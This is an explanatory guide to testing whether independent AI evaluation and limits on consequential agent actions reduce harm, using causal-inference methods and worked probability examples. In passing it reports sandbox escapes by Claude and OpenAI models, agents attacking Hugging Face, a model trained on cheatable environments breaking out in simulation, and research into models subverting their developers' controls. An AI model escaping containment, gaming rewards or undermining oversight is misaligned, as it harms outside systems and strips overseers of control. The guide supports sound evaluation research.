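# How to test whether independent AI evaluation and limits on consequential AI actions reduce harm

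## What the two safeguards are and what it means to say they work

Third-party evaluation and action limits are two safeguards for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In third-party evaluation, an organisation that neither built an AI system nor belongs to its builder examines the system or the company that made it. An action limit is any rule or mechanism that blocks a consequential action by an AI system or holds it for a check. A consequential action is one that is hard to undo or that can seriously affect people, money, data or infrastructure. Limits matter mostly for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps on their own. Companies, governments and researchers have promoted both safeguards expecting them to reduce harm, but establishing whether they do is harder than it looks.

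Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, agreed in November 2026 to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will check: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected unreleased models, copies saved partway through training, and records of behaviour that its own monitors had flagged. If Apollo finds a problem before a model goes on sale, OpenAI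 can fix the model or hold it back.

As an example of an action limit, suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent's password also opens the production database, which holds the company's live customer records, and the agent mistakes this database for the test data. It writes a command that would delete everything. Before the command runs, software detects a deletion on a live system, holds the command and asks the engineer for approval, which the engineer refuses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar limit that is real. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to detect a model trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

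A limit acts on the dangerous command directly. An evaluation changes nothing until somebody acts on what the evaluators found.

### Forms of third-party evaluation

The simplest form of independent evaluation is a one-off test of a finished or nearly finished model. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) recounts that, before the embedded programmes of 2026, companies brought in outside researchers to measure what models could do and to find safety gaps the companies had missed. A one-off test shows how a model behaved under the conditions the tester set up. It can also do damage. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during testing. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment had left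 them with internet access. Any assessment of whether evaluation reduces harm has to subtract the harm from incidents like these.

An audit of company practices looks at the organisation. In its *voluntary commitments*, Anthropic lists certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure any model. Auditors can also examine a company's reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose. They had access only to the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

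An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company, close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists what this access allows: observing models during training, following decisions about how to build and deploy them, speaking directly to staff, and verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments. Because an embedded evaluator can test models and audit practices at the same time, it will be harder to tell afterwards which part of the work helped.

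### Forms of action limits

An outright ban prevents the agent from taking the action. For example, an engineer can give a coding agent an account without permission to delete anything, so it hardly matters whether the agent decides to delete something. Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, which is a ban that allows exceptions.

With an approval prompt, a person allows or refuses each action. This is more flexible than a ban, but it depends on the person's attention, so tests should measure how consistently the person pays attention. With automated review, a separate model makes the decision. Anthropic uses either classifiers of this kind or isolation for the most autonomous agents its own staff run.

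An isolated environment, or sandbox, lets the agent act freely but cuts it off from systems where its actions could do harm. This protects those systems only if the isolation holds. After the July incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI had disclosed a different failure, in which its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a properly sealed sandbox.

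Companies tend to combine these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring together. Monitoring counts as an action limit only if it can intervene in time. Anthropic also reviews records of its agents' work afterward, which can reveal that a database was deleted but happens too late to prevent the deletion.

### What exists in late 2026

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators. On September 18, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. On October 15, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR (*An update on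 independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Companies had more power over METR's earlier work. In the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it did not redact anything. By November, the terms restricted METR less. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could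 redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

On November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named OpenAI's four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Their terms differ. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, unpaid project with access that the lab does not consider employee-like. OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and may request redactions, but the full text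 goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September would give a company time to fix a problem before the evaluator makes it public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research has complained that OpenAI narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation.

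These terms affect any later test of whether evaluation works, because a researcher who counts the problems that evaluators publish will miss any that were redacted. In Transluce's case, the count will also leave out any problems in internal-only models.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI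 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as formalising self-regulation. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories will meet regularly to work out common safety standards, as Mascellino notes, and the accord leaves room for later laws or regulations.

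The agreements between companies and evaluators are therefore the firmest commitments. Transluce's published terms cover access, staffing, disputes and publication, but they don't require OpenAI to act on a finding.

### Three things people mean by "it works"

Saying that a safeguard works can mean that it performs well in a test. For example, a classifier stops 95 of 100 staged escape attempts, or an evaluator finds a flaw deliberately hidden in a model. It can also mean that companies comply by commissioning the evaluation or switching on the limit, and by responding to any problems it reveals. Or it can mean that the safeguard reduces harm, so that fewer databases are lost and fewer strangers' systems are broken into than would be without it.

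Detecting a problem does not ensure that people act on it. Anthropic runs automated monitors over its training environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards, to find the ones where a model could cheat. In some cases the monitors flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. The monitors would have scored well on those cases in a test, even though the human response failed.

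Harm can also occur despite compliance. Before the July incidents, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. Someone checking whether the instructions set a boundary could have recorded compliance, even though the connection was open.

Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models, deployed the classifier, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and asked its partners to adopt new practices, all within about a month. If such incidents become rarer, the cause could be the classifier, but it could as easily be one of the other changes or a newer, better-behaved model.

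According to Constantin, OpenAI defines a "safety claim" as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, with its conditions, assumptions and limits spelled out. Claims about safeguards should meet the same standard. The most important claim for deciding whether to require, fund or rely on a safeguard is that it reduces harm. Evaluation may have other benefits, which need different evidence. For example, Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can give the public a better-informed account of risks and benefits, which would be useful even if accidents continued at the same rate.

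### Some basic concepts

Saying that a safeguard reduced harm means that the same people or firms would have experienced more harm without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual directly, so researchers look for a comparison group, which consists of cases without the safeguard that can stand in for the counterfactual.

Anthropic, for example, suspects that its quality checks on training environments prevented worse incidents than the ones it had. To see what a model might do without those checks, it trained one on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations modelled partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before the extra training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several public Claude models. The earlier version is a good comparison because the two versions differ only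 in the extra training. Still, all the harm was simulated, and the model's exposure to environments that allowed cheating was extreme. When Anthropic reviewed its ordinary training mix in the spring, it flagged problems in a little over 10% of environments, and not all of those problems allowed cheating.

Comparisons between companies usually suffer from selection bias, meaning that the companies with the safeguard already differed from those without it. Suppose that careful companies have two serious incidents a year and careless ones six, whether or not anyone evaluates them, and that only careful companies invite evaluators in. A simple comparison would suggest that evaluators prevent four incidents per company per year, when in fact they prevent none. Selection bias can also make evaluation look useless or even harmful. OpenAI promised employee-like access after its agents had attacked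 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If companies generally call in evaluators after a disaster, the companies with evaluators will tend to be those that have had disasters.

Two error rates describe how well a check performs. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions, or of real problems, that it lets through. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. For example, if an agent takes 10,000 actions a week and 20 are dangerous, a check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2% stops, on average, 18 of the dangerous actions and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Although both error rates seem low, the engineer who reviews the blocked actions sees about eleven false alarms for every dangerous action.

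Any such rate is an estimate from a limited number of trials, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. If a check misses 10 of 100 staged attacks, the interval for its miss rate runs from about 6% to 17%. With 100 misses in 1,000 attacks, it narrows to between 8% and 12%. A larger sample does not reduce selection bias, so a study of a thousand companies that chose their own evaluators can give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

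## Stating the claim so that each step can be checked

The claim that evaluation makes AI safer is too vague to test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. One of its examples is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim that it can reason at graduate level in general, because general reasoning is abstract and the questions don't measure it directly. Safety is abstract too, so a testable claim would name a harm, a group and a period, for example that companies with embedded evaluators will have fewer break-ins by their agents over the next two years than they would have had without the evaluators.

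Even a claim that precise gives only one number at the end of a long process, so if break-ins don't fall, nobody will know why. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends that governance proposals specify how the harm arises, where a rule can intervene, and what evidence would distinguish between competing causal accounts. For third-party evaluation and action limits, this means writing down each step between the safeguard and the harm, with a probability for each.

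### From a flaw to a fix

Suppose a model has a serious flaw that its developer would otherwise have left in place. An evaluation prevents the resulting harm only if the evaluator has access to the part of the system that contains the flaw, finds it and reports it truthfully, and only if someone then acts on the report and the fix works. The share of harm prevented is

R = a × d × t × m × f

where *a* is the probability of access, *d* of detection, *t* of a truthful report, *m* of action and *f* of an effective fix. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so *d* is the chance of finding a flaw that the evaluator can reach. The probability that a flaw exists in the first place is not in the formula, because it changes the harm with and without evaluation by the same proportion. It does affect how much harm there is to prevent. If serious flaws are very rare, even an excellent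 evaluator will prevent little.

As an example with invented numbers, let access be 0.8, detection 0.5, truthful reporting 0.9, action 0.5 and an effective fix 0.7. Out of 100 serious flaws, the evaluator can reach 80, finds 40 and truthfully reports 36. Companies act on 18 of those, and the fix works for 12.6 on average. If all flaws are equally harmful, the evaluation reduces harm by 12.6%.

Health researchers use similar arithmetic. *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* (Galactionova, Tediosi and colleagues, 2015) cites an earlier estimate that malaria drugs with a theoretical efficacy of 98% were about 38% effective in practice. Some patients never reach a provider, some providers give the wrong drug, and some patients stop treatment early. *malERA*, a research agenda for eliminating malaria, calls this "effectiveness decay" and recommends finding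 the step with the greatest loss before choosing a remedy.

### Where to spend effort

In the invented example, perfect detection would raise the reduction in harm from 12.6% to 25.2%. The evaluator would find all 80 flaws within its reach and report 72, but companies would act on only 36, and about a third of those fixes would fail. Perfect truthfulness would add only 1.4 percentage points to the original 12.6%, since reporting is already good. Raising both detection and action from 0.5 to 0.7 would give 24.7%, almost as much as perfect detection, and would probably be easier.

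Ten extra percentage points help most at the weakest step, where they are the largest proportional gain. But that step may also be the most expensive to improve, so a funder should compare what the same money would buy at each step. For example, hiring better testers is a poor investment if the company ignores their reports.

The malaria study found a similar pattern in Nigeria. About 84% of the young children with malaria fevers in its model received some care, but fewer than a third were cured. Galactionova and colleagues estimated that the cure rate would rise to about 63% if every treated child received the recommended drug, and that getting the remaining children to a provider would add much less. They concluded that modest improvements at several steps generally do more than a large improvement at one.

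### Measuring each step

The first step needs a definition of a serious flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting problems in AI systems, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes trivial problems, so the tester has to add a threshold for severity. The tester can then track flaws that anyone finds after release and work out which were already present during the evaluation.

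To measure access, the tester can list every model, safeguard and internal record that could contain a serious flaw, then calculate the share that the evaluator could examine before the company's decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, so the share is often low. Contracts can reduce the share to zero. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school whose licence for an AI platform would have forbidden any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

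Planted tests can measure detection directly, but detection also depends on who is looking and when. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 between March and August. The agent's performance also shifted at times when the company had logged no changes. The paper estimates that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest recorded one had occurred. This estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, but it means that a detection rate should be reported with its date, because an evaluator cannot find flaws that appear after the evaluation.

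A report has to be truthful, which a backcheck can test, and has to reach someone who can fix the problem. *FLARE-AI* notes that even experienced researchers struggle to find the right reporting channel, and that a developer who receives a report does not by default pass it on to others. If a flaw affects four companies' models and the evaluator tells only one of them, the reporting step has failed for the other three.

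For action, the tester should count how many serious findings led to a change and compare that share with how often the company fixed similar flaws that nobody outside had reported, because it might have fixed the reported flaws anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in the UK and the US have found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed before release. These cases show that the whole chain can work, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems the institutes missed and how many of their findings the developers ignored.

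*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing safety test results from before and after a company adds safeguards. With only the later result, a reader can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. The second test should include new cases, since a developer can fix the exact examples in a report without fixing the underlying flaw.

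### From a proposed action to a prevented harm

The chain for an action limit is shorter. An agent proposes a dangerous action, the action reaches the check, the check stops it, and no other route leads to the same harm. The share of harm prevented is

R = r × (1 − miss rate) × n

where *r* is the share of dangerous actions that reach the check and *n* is the probability that a stopped action does not lead to the same harm some other way.

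In the earlier example, an agent proposes 20 dangerous actions a week and a check misses 10% of those that reach it. If all 20 reach the check, it stops 18 on average. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that four of the 20 run through a script the check does not cover, and that the harm happens anyway in a quarter of the cases where the check stops an action, perhaps because the agent tries a different command or an engineer runs the original one by hand. Sixteen actions then reach the check, which stops 14.4 on average, and the harm is prevented in 10.8 cases. The check stops 90% of the actions that reach it but prevents only 54% of the harm. Even if it missed none of those 16 actions, that figure would rise only to 60%.

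Public reports are a poor guide to how often agents propose dangerous actions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analyses 336 records of agent failures and warns against using them to estimate rates, since they include only what people chose to disclose. The registry also shows that tests built entirely around attackers leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong database.

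Incident replay gives better numbers for a particular setting. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructs real incidents and reruns them with one element changed. Whether the harm recurred depended mostly on the environment and the task, and less on the model. A company therefore can't assume that another company's rate applies to it just because both use the same model. The experiments also show that an intervention can reduce harm before any action reaches a check. When the researchers added a note that stated a hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate stayed between 83% and 98%, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

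### When multiplying gives the wrong answer

The formula is exact if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Testers often estimate each step's probability separately, using data from different companies or different flaws, and multiply the averages. This gives the wrong answer when the steps are correlated.

Suppose two companies have the same number of flaws. The first gives evaluators access to all its systems and acts on 80% of reports. The second gives access to 60% of its systems and acts on 20% of reports. Average access is still 0.8 and average action 0.5, as in the earlier example, but the true reduction in harm is 14.5% instead of 12.6%, because most reports go to the company that acts on more of them. If the company that gives full access is instead the one that acts on only 20% of reports, perhaps because it invited evaluators mainly for publicity, the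 reduction is 10.7%.

A larger error arises if the worst flaws are the hardest to find. Suppose 10% of flaws cause 90% of the harm, and evaluators detect only 10% of those serious flaws but 50% of all flaws. The reduction in harm falls from 12.6% to about 3.6%, even though evaluators find as many flaws as before. Testers should therefore weight each flaw by the harm it could cause, or at least report detection separately for the most serious flaws.

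### Adding deterrence

The chain for evaluation starts with a flaw that the evaluator might find. But a company that expects an evaluation may fix the flaw before the evaluator arrives, or avoid creating it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that companies may invest in stronger protections earlier if they anticipate independent review. This is plausible but remains a conjecture for AI. If deterrence removes a share *D* of the harm in advance, the total reduction is

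1 − (1 − D) × (1 − R)

With the earlier R of 12.6% and an invented D of 20%, the total reduction is about 30%. Deterrence could also be negative. A company might take less care because it expects outsiders to catch its mistakes. If that increased harm by a little over 14%, it would cancel the 12.6% reduction. Likewise, engineers who trust an action limit might give an agent broader permissions.

D depends on the steps in the chain. Suppose fixing a flaw early costs a company $2 million, and being caught with it costs $10 million. With the example's probabilities, the chance that an evaluator reaches the flaw, finds it and reports it, and that someone then penalises the company, is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18%. The expected penalty is $1.8 million, so a company that cares only about money will wait. If the probability of finding the flaw rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected penalty becomes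 $2.16 million and the company fixes the flaw early. A small improvement in testing can therefore have a large deterrent effect, but only if it changes a company's decision.

The Brazilian experiment in Litschig and Zamboni (2018), *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, fits this reasoning. The government told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that they had a 25% chance of an audit within a year, compared with about 5% elsewhere. The share of audited funds involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, from 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 17 points. This is a D of about a half, with wide uncertainty. The higher audit risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services. Litschig and Zamboni suggest this is because purchasing officials leave a paper trail and can go to prison, whereas a clinic worker's absence is hard to prove and can lead to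 dismissal at worst. They could not rule out that corruption had moved to funds the auditors did not examine. For AI companies that face no penalty for a bad evaluation, the health result may be the better guide, although damage to their reputation could serve as a penalty.

An audit can also change later behaviour. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used random audits of American taxpayers and found that the extra tax people paid in later years was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself recovered, so counting only the money from the original audit would miss most of the effect. However, tax authorities can compel payment, and the figure excludes any effect on people who only heard about the audits.

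Deterrence makes the number of findings hard to interpret. If evaluators find fewer flaws each year, companies may be building better models, or they may be getting better at hiding problems. Measuring D requires a count of flaws that doesn't depend on the evaluator's reports. Ideally, the chance of being evaluated would also vary at random, as in Brazil.

### Findings that cannot change a decision

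The value of information is the reduction in expected loss from making a decision after seeing a result instead of before. Zhang and Esposito prove that, in their model, an evaluation has no value if repairs cannot change in response to it. This holds no matter how accurate the evaluation is or how often the company repeats it. The company just loses what it spent on the evaluation. The value is also zero if the best repair would be the same whatever the evaluation found.

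An invented example shows how this can happen even when a company is willing to act. A company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. Delaying the release would cost $30 million and let the company find and fix any flaw. Without a test, the expected harm from releasing the model is $20 million, so the company releases it. If the company has a test that detects half of such flaws and gives no false alarms, it delays when the test finds a flaw and releases otherwise. Its expected loss falls to $13 million, so the test is worth $7 million.

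If delay costs only $5 million, the company should delay even without a test. It should also delay after a clean result, which would still leave an 11% chance of a flaw and an expected harm of about $11 million, so the same test is now worth nothing. In the original case, the test would also be worth nothing if the company had promised investors a launch date and would release the model whatever the test found.

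Zhang and Esposito looked for this problem in the interviewing agent's records. Evaluation findings arrived about every two weeks, but engineers changed the live agent's behaviour only three times in five months and never cited a finding in the change log. Findings may have arrived faster than engineers could act on them, though the records would look the same if engineers bundled many changes into each release. Reviewers noticed a sharp decline in a test version, whose average rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10. That decline never reached the live agent, but the records don't show whether the reviews were the reason. Because the company evaluated the agent throughout, the study can't establish whether evaluation caused the agent's improvement.

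*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends specifying which decisions will depend on an evaluation before building the evaluation. A template in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records the decision, who makes it, its purpose, the consequences of an error and whether the decision is reversible. For a safeguard test, the template would be more useful if it also recorded what the decision-maker would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the decision-maker would do the same thing either way, the finding cannot reduce harm by changing the decision, though the evaluation might still deter companies from leaving flaws in place.

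### Writing down what would count as failure

Before collecting any data, the tester should write down which observation at each step would count against the safeguard. Otherwise, someone can later interpret almost any result in the safeguard's favor. For example, they could say that evaluators who find many flaws are effective, and that evaluators who find few must have deterred them. The thresholds below are invented, and a real test would need to justify its own.

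| Step | What to measure | What would count against the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A serious flaw exists | Serious flaws the evaluator finds that the company did not know about | The company already knew of nine in ten |
| Access | Share of relevant systems and records the evaluator could examine in time | Below 60% |
| Detection | Share of planted flaws the evaluator finds | Below 30% |
| Truthful report | Agreement between the report and a backcheck | The report omits or softens more than one serious finding in ten |
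| Action | Share of serious findings that lead to a change within 90 days | No higher than for similar flaws that no outsider reported |
| Effective fix | Failures on new test cases before and after the fix | Failures fall by less than half |
| Deterrence | Flaws present before the evaluator arrives, where evaluation is likely and where it is unlikely | No fewer flaws where evaluation is likely |
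| A dangerous action is proposed | Dangerous proposals per 100,000 actions in the real environment | Too few for even a perfect check to repay its cost |
| The action reaches the check | Share of dangerous actions in complete logs that went through the check | Below 80% |
| The check stops it | Miss rate on staged dangerous actions | Above 20% |
| No other route | Share of stopped actions followed by the same harm within a week | Above one third |

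*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), already proposes that developers state in their reports on chemical and biological dangers what evidence would have changed their conclusions, and whether they preregistered it, meaning recorded it publicly or with a credible third party before testing. In its made-up example, a company tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

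A preregistration can also fix the wording of the conclusions. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of how language models turn written theories into programs, specified which sentences its authors could write under each outcome. It also required them to confirm that a run had gone as planned before judging whether the result supported the hypothesis, since a broken run can look like evidence against it. In a test of evaluators, a crash in the tester's own software makes the run invalid, but if the company cancels the evaluator's account halfway through, the run is valid and the safeguard has failed at the access step.

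Preregistration doesn't help much if the tester has already tried many versions and registered the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and which models they tried. For further protection, testers can register a test for a model that does not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this for research that uses language models. It tried its protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models that came out later. Someone testing a safeguard could likewise set the thresholds now, before anyone knows how each company's next model will behave, and apply them when it is released.

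## Finding out what would have happened without the safeguard

A company can measure every step between a safeguard and a harm and still not know how much harm it would have suffered without the safeguard. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) recommends that evaluators identify counterfactuals at the start of their work. Researchers can estimate a counterfactual in several ways, and the weaker methods rely on more assumptions.

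### Why simple comparisons mislead

The easiest approach is to compare incidents before and after a company adopts a safeguard, but this can make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a company averages four serious incidents a year. After a year with nine, it invites evaluators in, and the next year it has four. The evaluators seem to have prevented five incidents, although the company only returned to its average.

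Developers also replace their models every few months, so the agents that ran before the evaluation are rarely the ones that run after it. A newer agent may make fewer mistakes, but engineers may also give it more permissions. Either change can hide a safeguard's effect or be mistaken for it.

A safeguard can also change how many incidents people notice. Suppose a company has 100 serious incidents a year and records 30 of them. Evaluators persuade it to keep better logs and fix some flaws, so the next year it has 70 incidents and records 60% of them. Actual incidents fell by 30%, but recorded incidents rose from 30 to 42.

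Comparisons of companies with and without evaluators are subject to selection bias, a problem workplace safety researchers have struggled with for decades. Levine, Toffel and Johnson explain in *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sends many of its inspectors to sites with recent accidents or complaints. This is probably why the results of earlier inspection studies varied so widely.

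### Random assignment

If a lottery decides who gets the safeguard, the groups with and without it otherwise differ only by chance. OSHA's largest inspection program outside construction already uses a lottery, because the agency can't inspect every hazardous workplace on its list. Levine, Toffel and Johnson planned to compare injuries, compliance and business survival among about 29,000 workplaces eligible for the lottery, following them for up to four years. They expected the study to cost only about $153,000 because government bodies already collect the data.

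An AI regulator could do the same. Suppose 5,000 companies run agents that can change customer records, and the regulator can afford to send evaluators to only 1,000 of them, which it chooses at random. A year later, 9% of the chosen companies have had a serious incident, compared with 12% of the rest.

Some companies will refuse to be evaluated. If 250 of the 1,000 refuse, the researcher should still count them in the group the lottery selected. Dropping them would bring back selection bias, since companies with something to hide are more likely to refuse. The difference of three percentage points is the effect of offering an evaluation. If the offer alone changes nothing and nobody outside the 1,000 gets an evaluation, the effect on companies that accept is 3 divided by 0.75, or four percentage points.

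Even when a lottery decides which companies are evaluated, a study will understate the benefit if evaluated companies record more of their incidents. The outcome should therefore come from a source that the safeguard doesn't affect, so customers' insurance claims would be better than the company's own incident log. A lottery also fails if companies in the two groups influence each other, or if there are too few companies.

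### Staggered introduction

Sometimes everyone will get the safeguard, but not all at once. A company with 40 engineering teams might switch on automated review for ten teams a month, in random order, from January to April. In February, twenty teams have it and twenty don't. If a new model arrives that month, it reaches both groups, so comparing them within the month separates the effect of the review from that of the model.

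The order in which teams start the review has to be random. If managers start with the most enthusiastic teams, the early comparison will be between enthusiastic teams and reluctant ones. Teams that know their start date may also rush risky work through beforehand, which makes the waiting teams look worse than they otherwise would. By April no comparison group is left, so the design can't show whether engineers learn to get around the review by the summer.

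A less obvious error is to use teams that already have the safeguard as the comparison group. Suppose automated review prevents one incident per team in its first month and two a month once staff have tuned it. The first batch of teams starts using it in January and the second in February. Between those months, prevented incidents per team rise from one to two in the first batch and from zero to one in the second. Both improve by one, so a researcher who compares the two batches will find no effect. The researcher should compare the second batch only with teams that are still waiting for the safeguard.

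Anthropic announced METR's access about a month before OpenAI named its assessors. Outside evaluation was therefore introduced at staggered times, in a sense, but the companies chose the dates, and one month is far too short to detect a difference in serious incidents.

### Difference-in-differences

When researchers can't control who gets the safeguard, they can compare changes instead of levels. In an invented example, companies that adopt outside evaluation go from an average of ten serious incidents a year to nine, while companies that don't go from six to eight. A before-and-after comparison of the evaluated companies would suggest that evaluation prevented one incident per company, and a comparison of the two groups in the second year alone would make the evaluated companies look worse. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the evaluated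 group: (9 − 10) − (8 − 6) = −3. Evaluation seems to have prevented three incidents per company.

This is correct only if the evaluated companies would also have had two more incidents without evaluation. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether incident counts in the two groups changed by similar amounts over several years beforehand. AI agents have rarely been in use long enough for that check. The assumption is likely to fail when a company calls in evaluators after an unusually bad year, or when one group gets a new model before the other.

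The estimate also depends on whether the change in the comparison group is treated as a number or a percentage. Incidents in that group rose by two, from six to eight, which is an increase of a third. If incidents at the evaluated companies would also have risen by a third, from 10 to 13.3, evaluation prevented 4.3 incidents instead of three. When use of agents is growing quickly, this choice can affect the estimate more than the safeguard does. Counting incidents per million agent actions helps, provided that the actions stay about equally risky.

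### Comparison around a legal threshold

Laws often apply only above a fixed threshold, and cases just above it may closely resemble cases just below. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it gives the developers of such models extra duties. A researcher could compare incidents involving models slightly above the threshold with those involving models slightly below it. With hundreds of cases on each side, this comparison can be more convincing than difference-in-differences.

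Few AI models fall near the line, and developers can choose which side theirs fall on. A cluster of models just below the line would suggest that some developers were avoiding the law, and those developers probably differ from the ones who crossed it. Developers above the line must also reduce risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evaluations they must do. The duty to report will also raise the number of recorded incidents only above the line. Finally, the result applies only near the line, and the most capable models are far above it.

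### Matched cases

A researcher can also pair each company that has the safeguard with a similar one that doesn't. For automated review, the pairs might match on size, industry, the model behind the agent, the agent's permissions and the previous year's incidents. Matching removes only the differences that the researcher measured. Levine, Toffel and Johnson warn that matching can produce highly inaccurate results for safety inspections, even though data on workplaces are much richer than data on AI agents.

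Researchers can calculate how large a hidden difference between companies would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that, after matching, companies with automated review are 40% less likely to have a serious incident. Unmeasured carelessness could explain that entire gap if it were about 2.7 times as common among the companies without review and made an incident about 2.7 times as likely. This is plausible, because careless companies tend to leave such checks off.

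Matching is weakest for the frontier developers, because no company without evaluators is similar enough to, say, OpenAI. Researchers sometimes build a substitute from a weighted average of other companies, choosing the weights so that the average tracks the developer's past record. With five or six candidates and about a year of relevant history, many weightings would fit the past equally well but produce different predictions.

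### How many teams a trial needs

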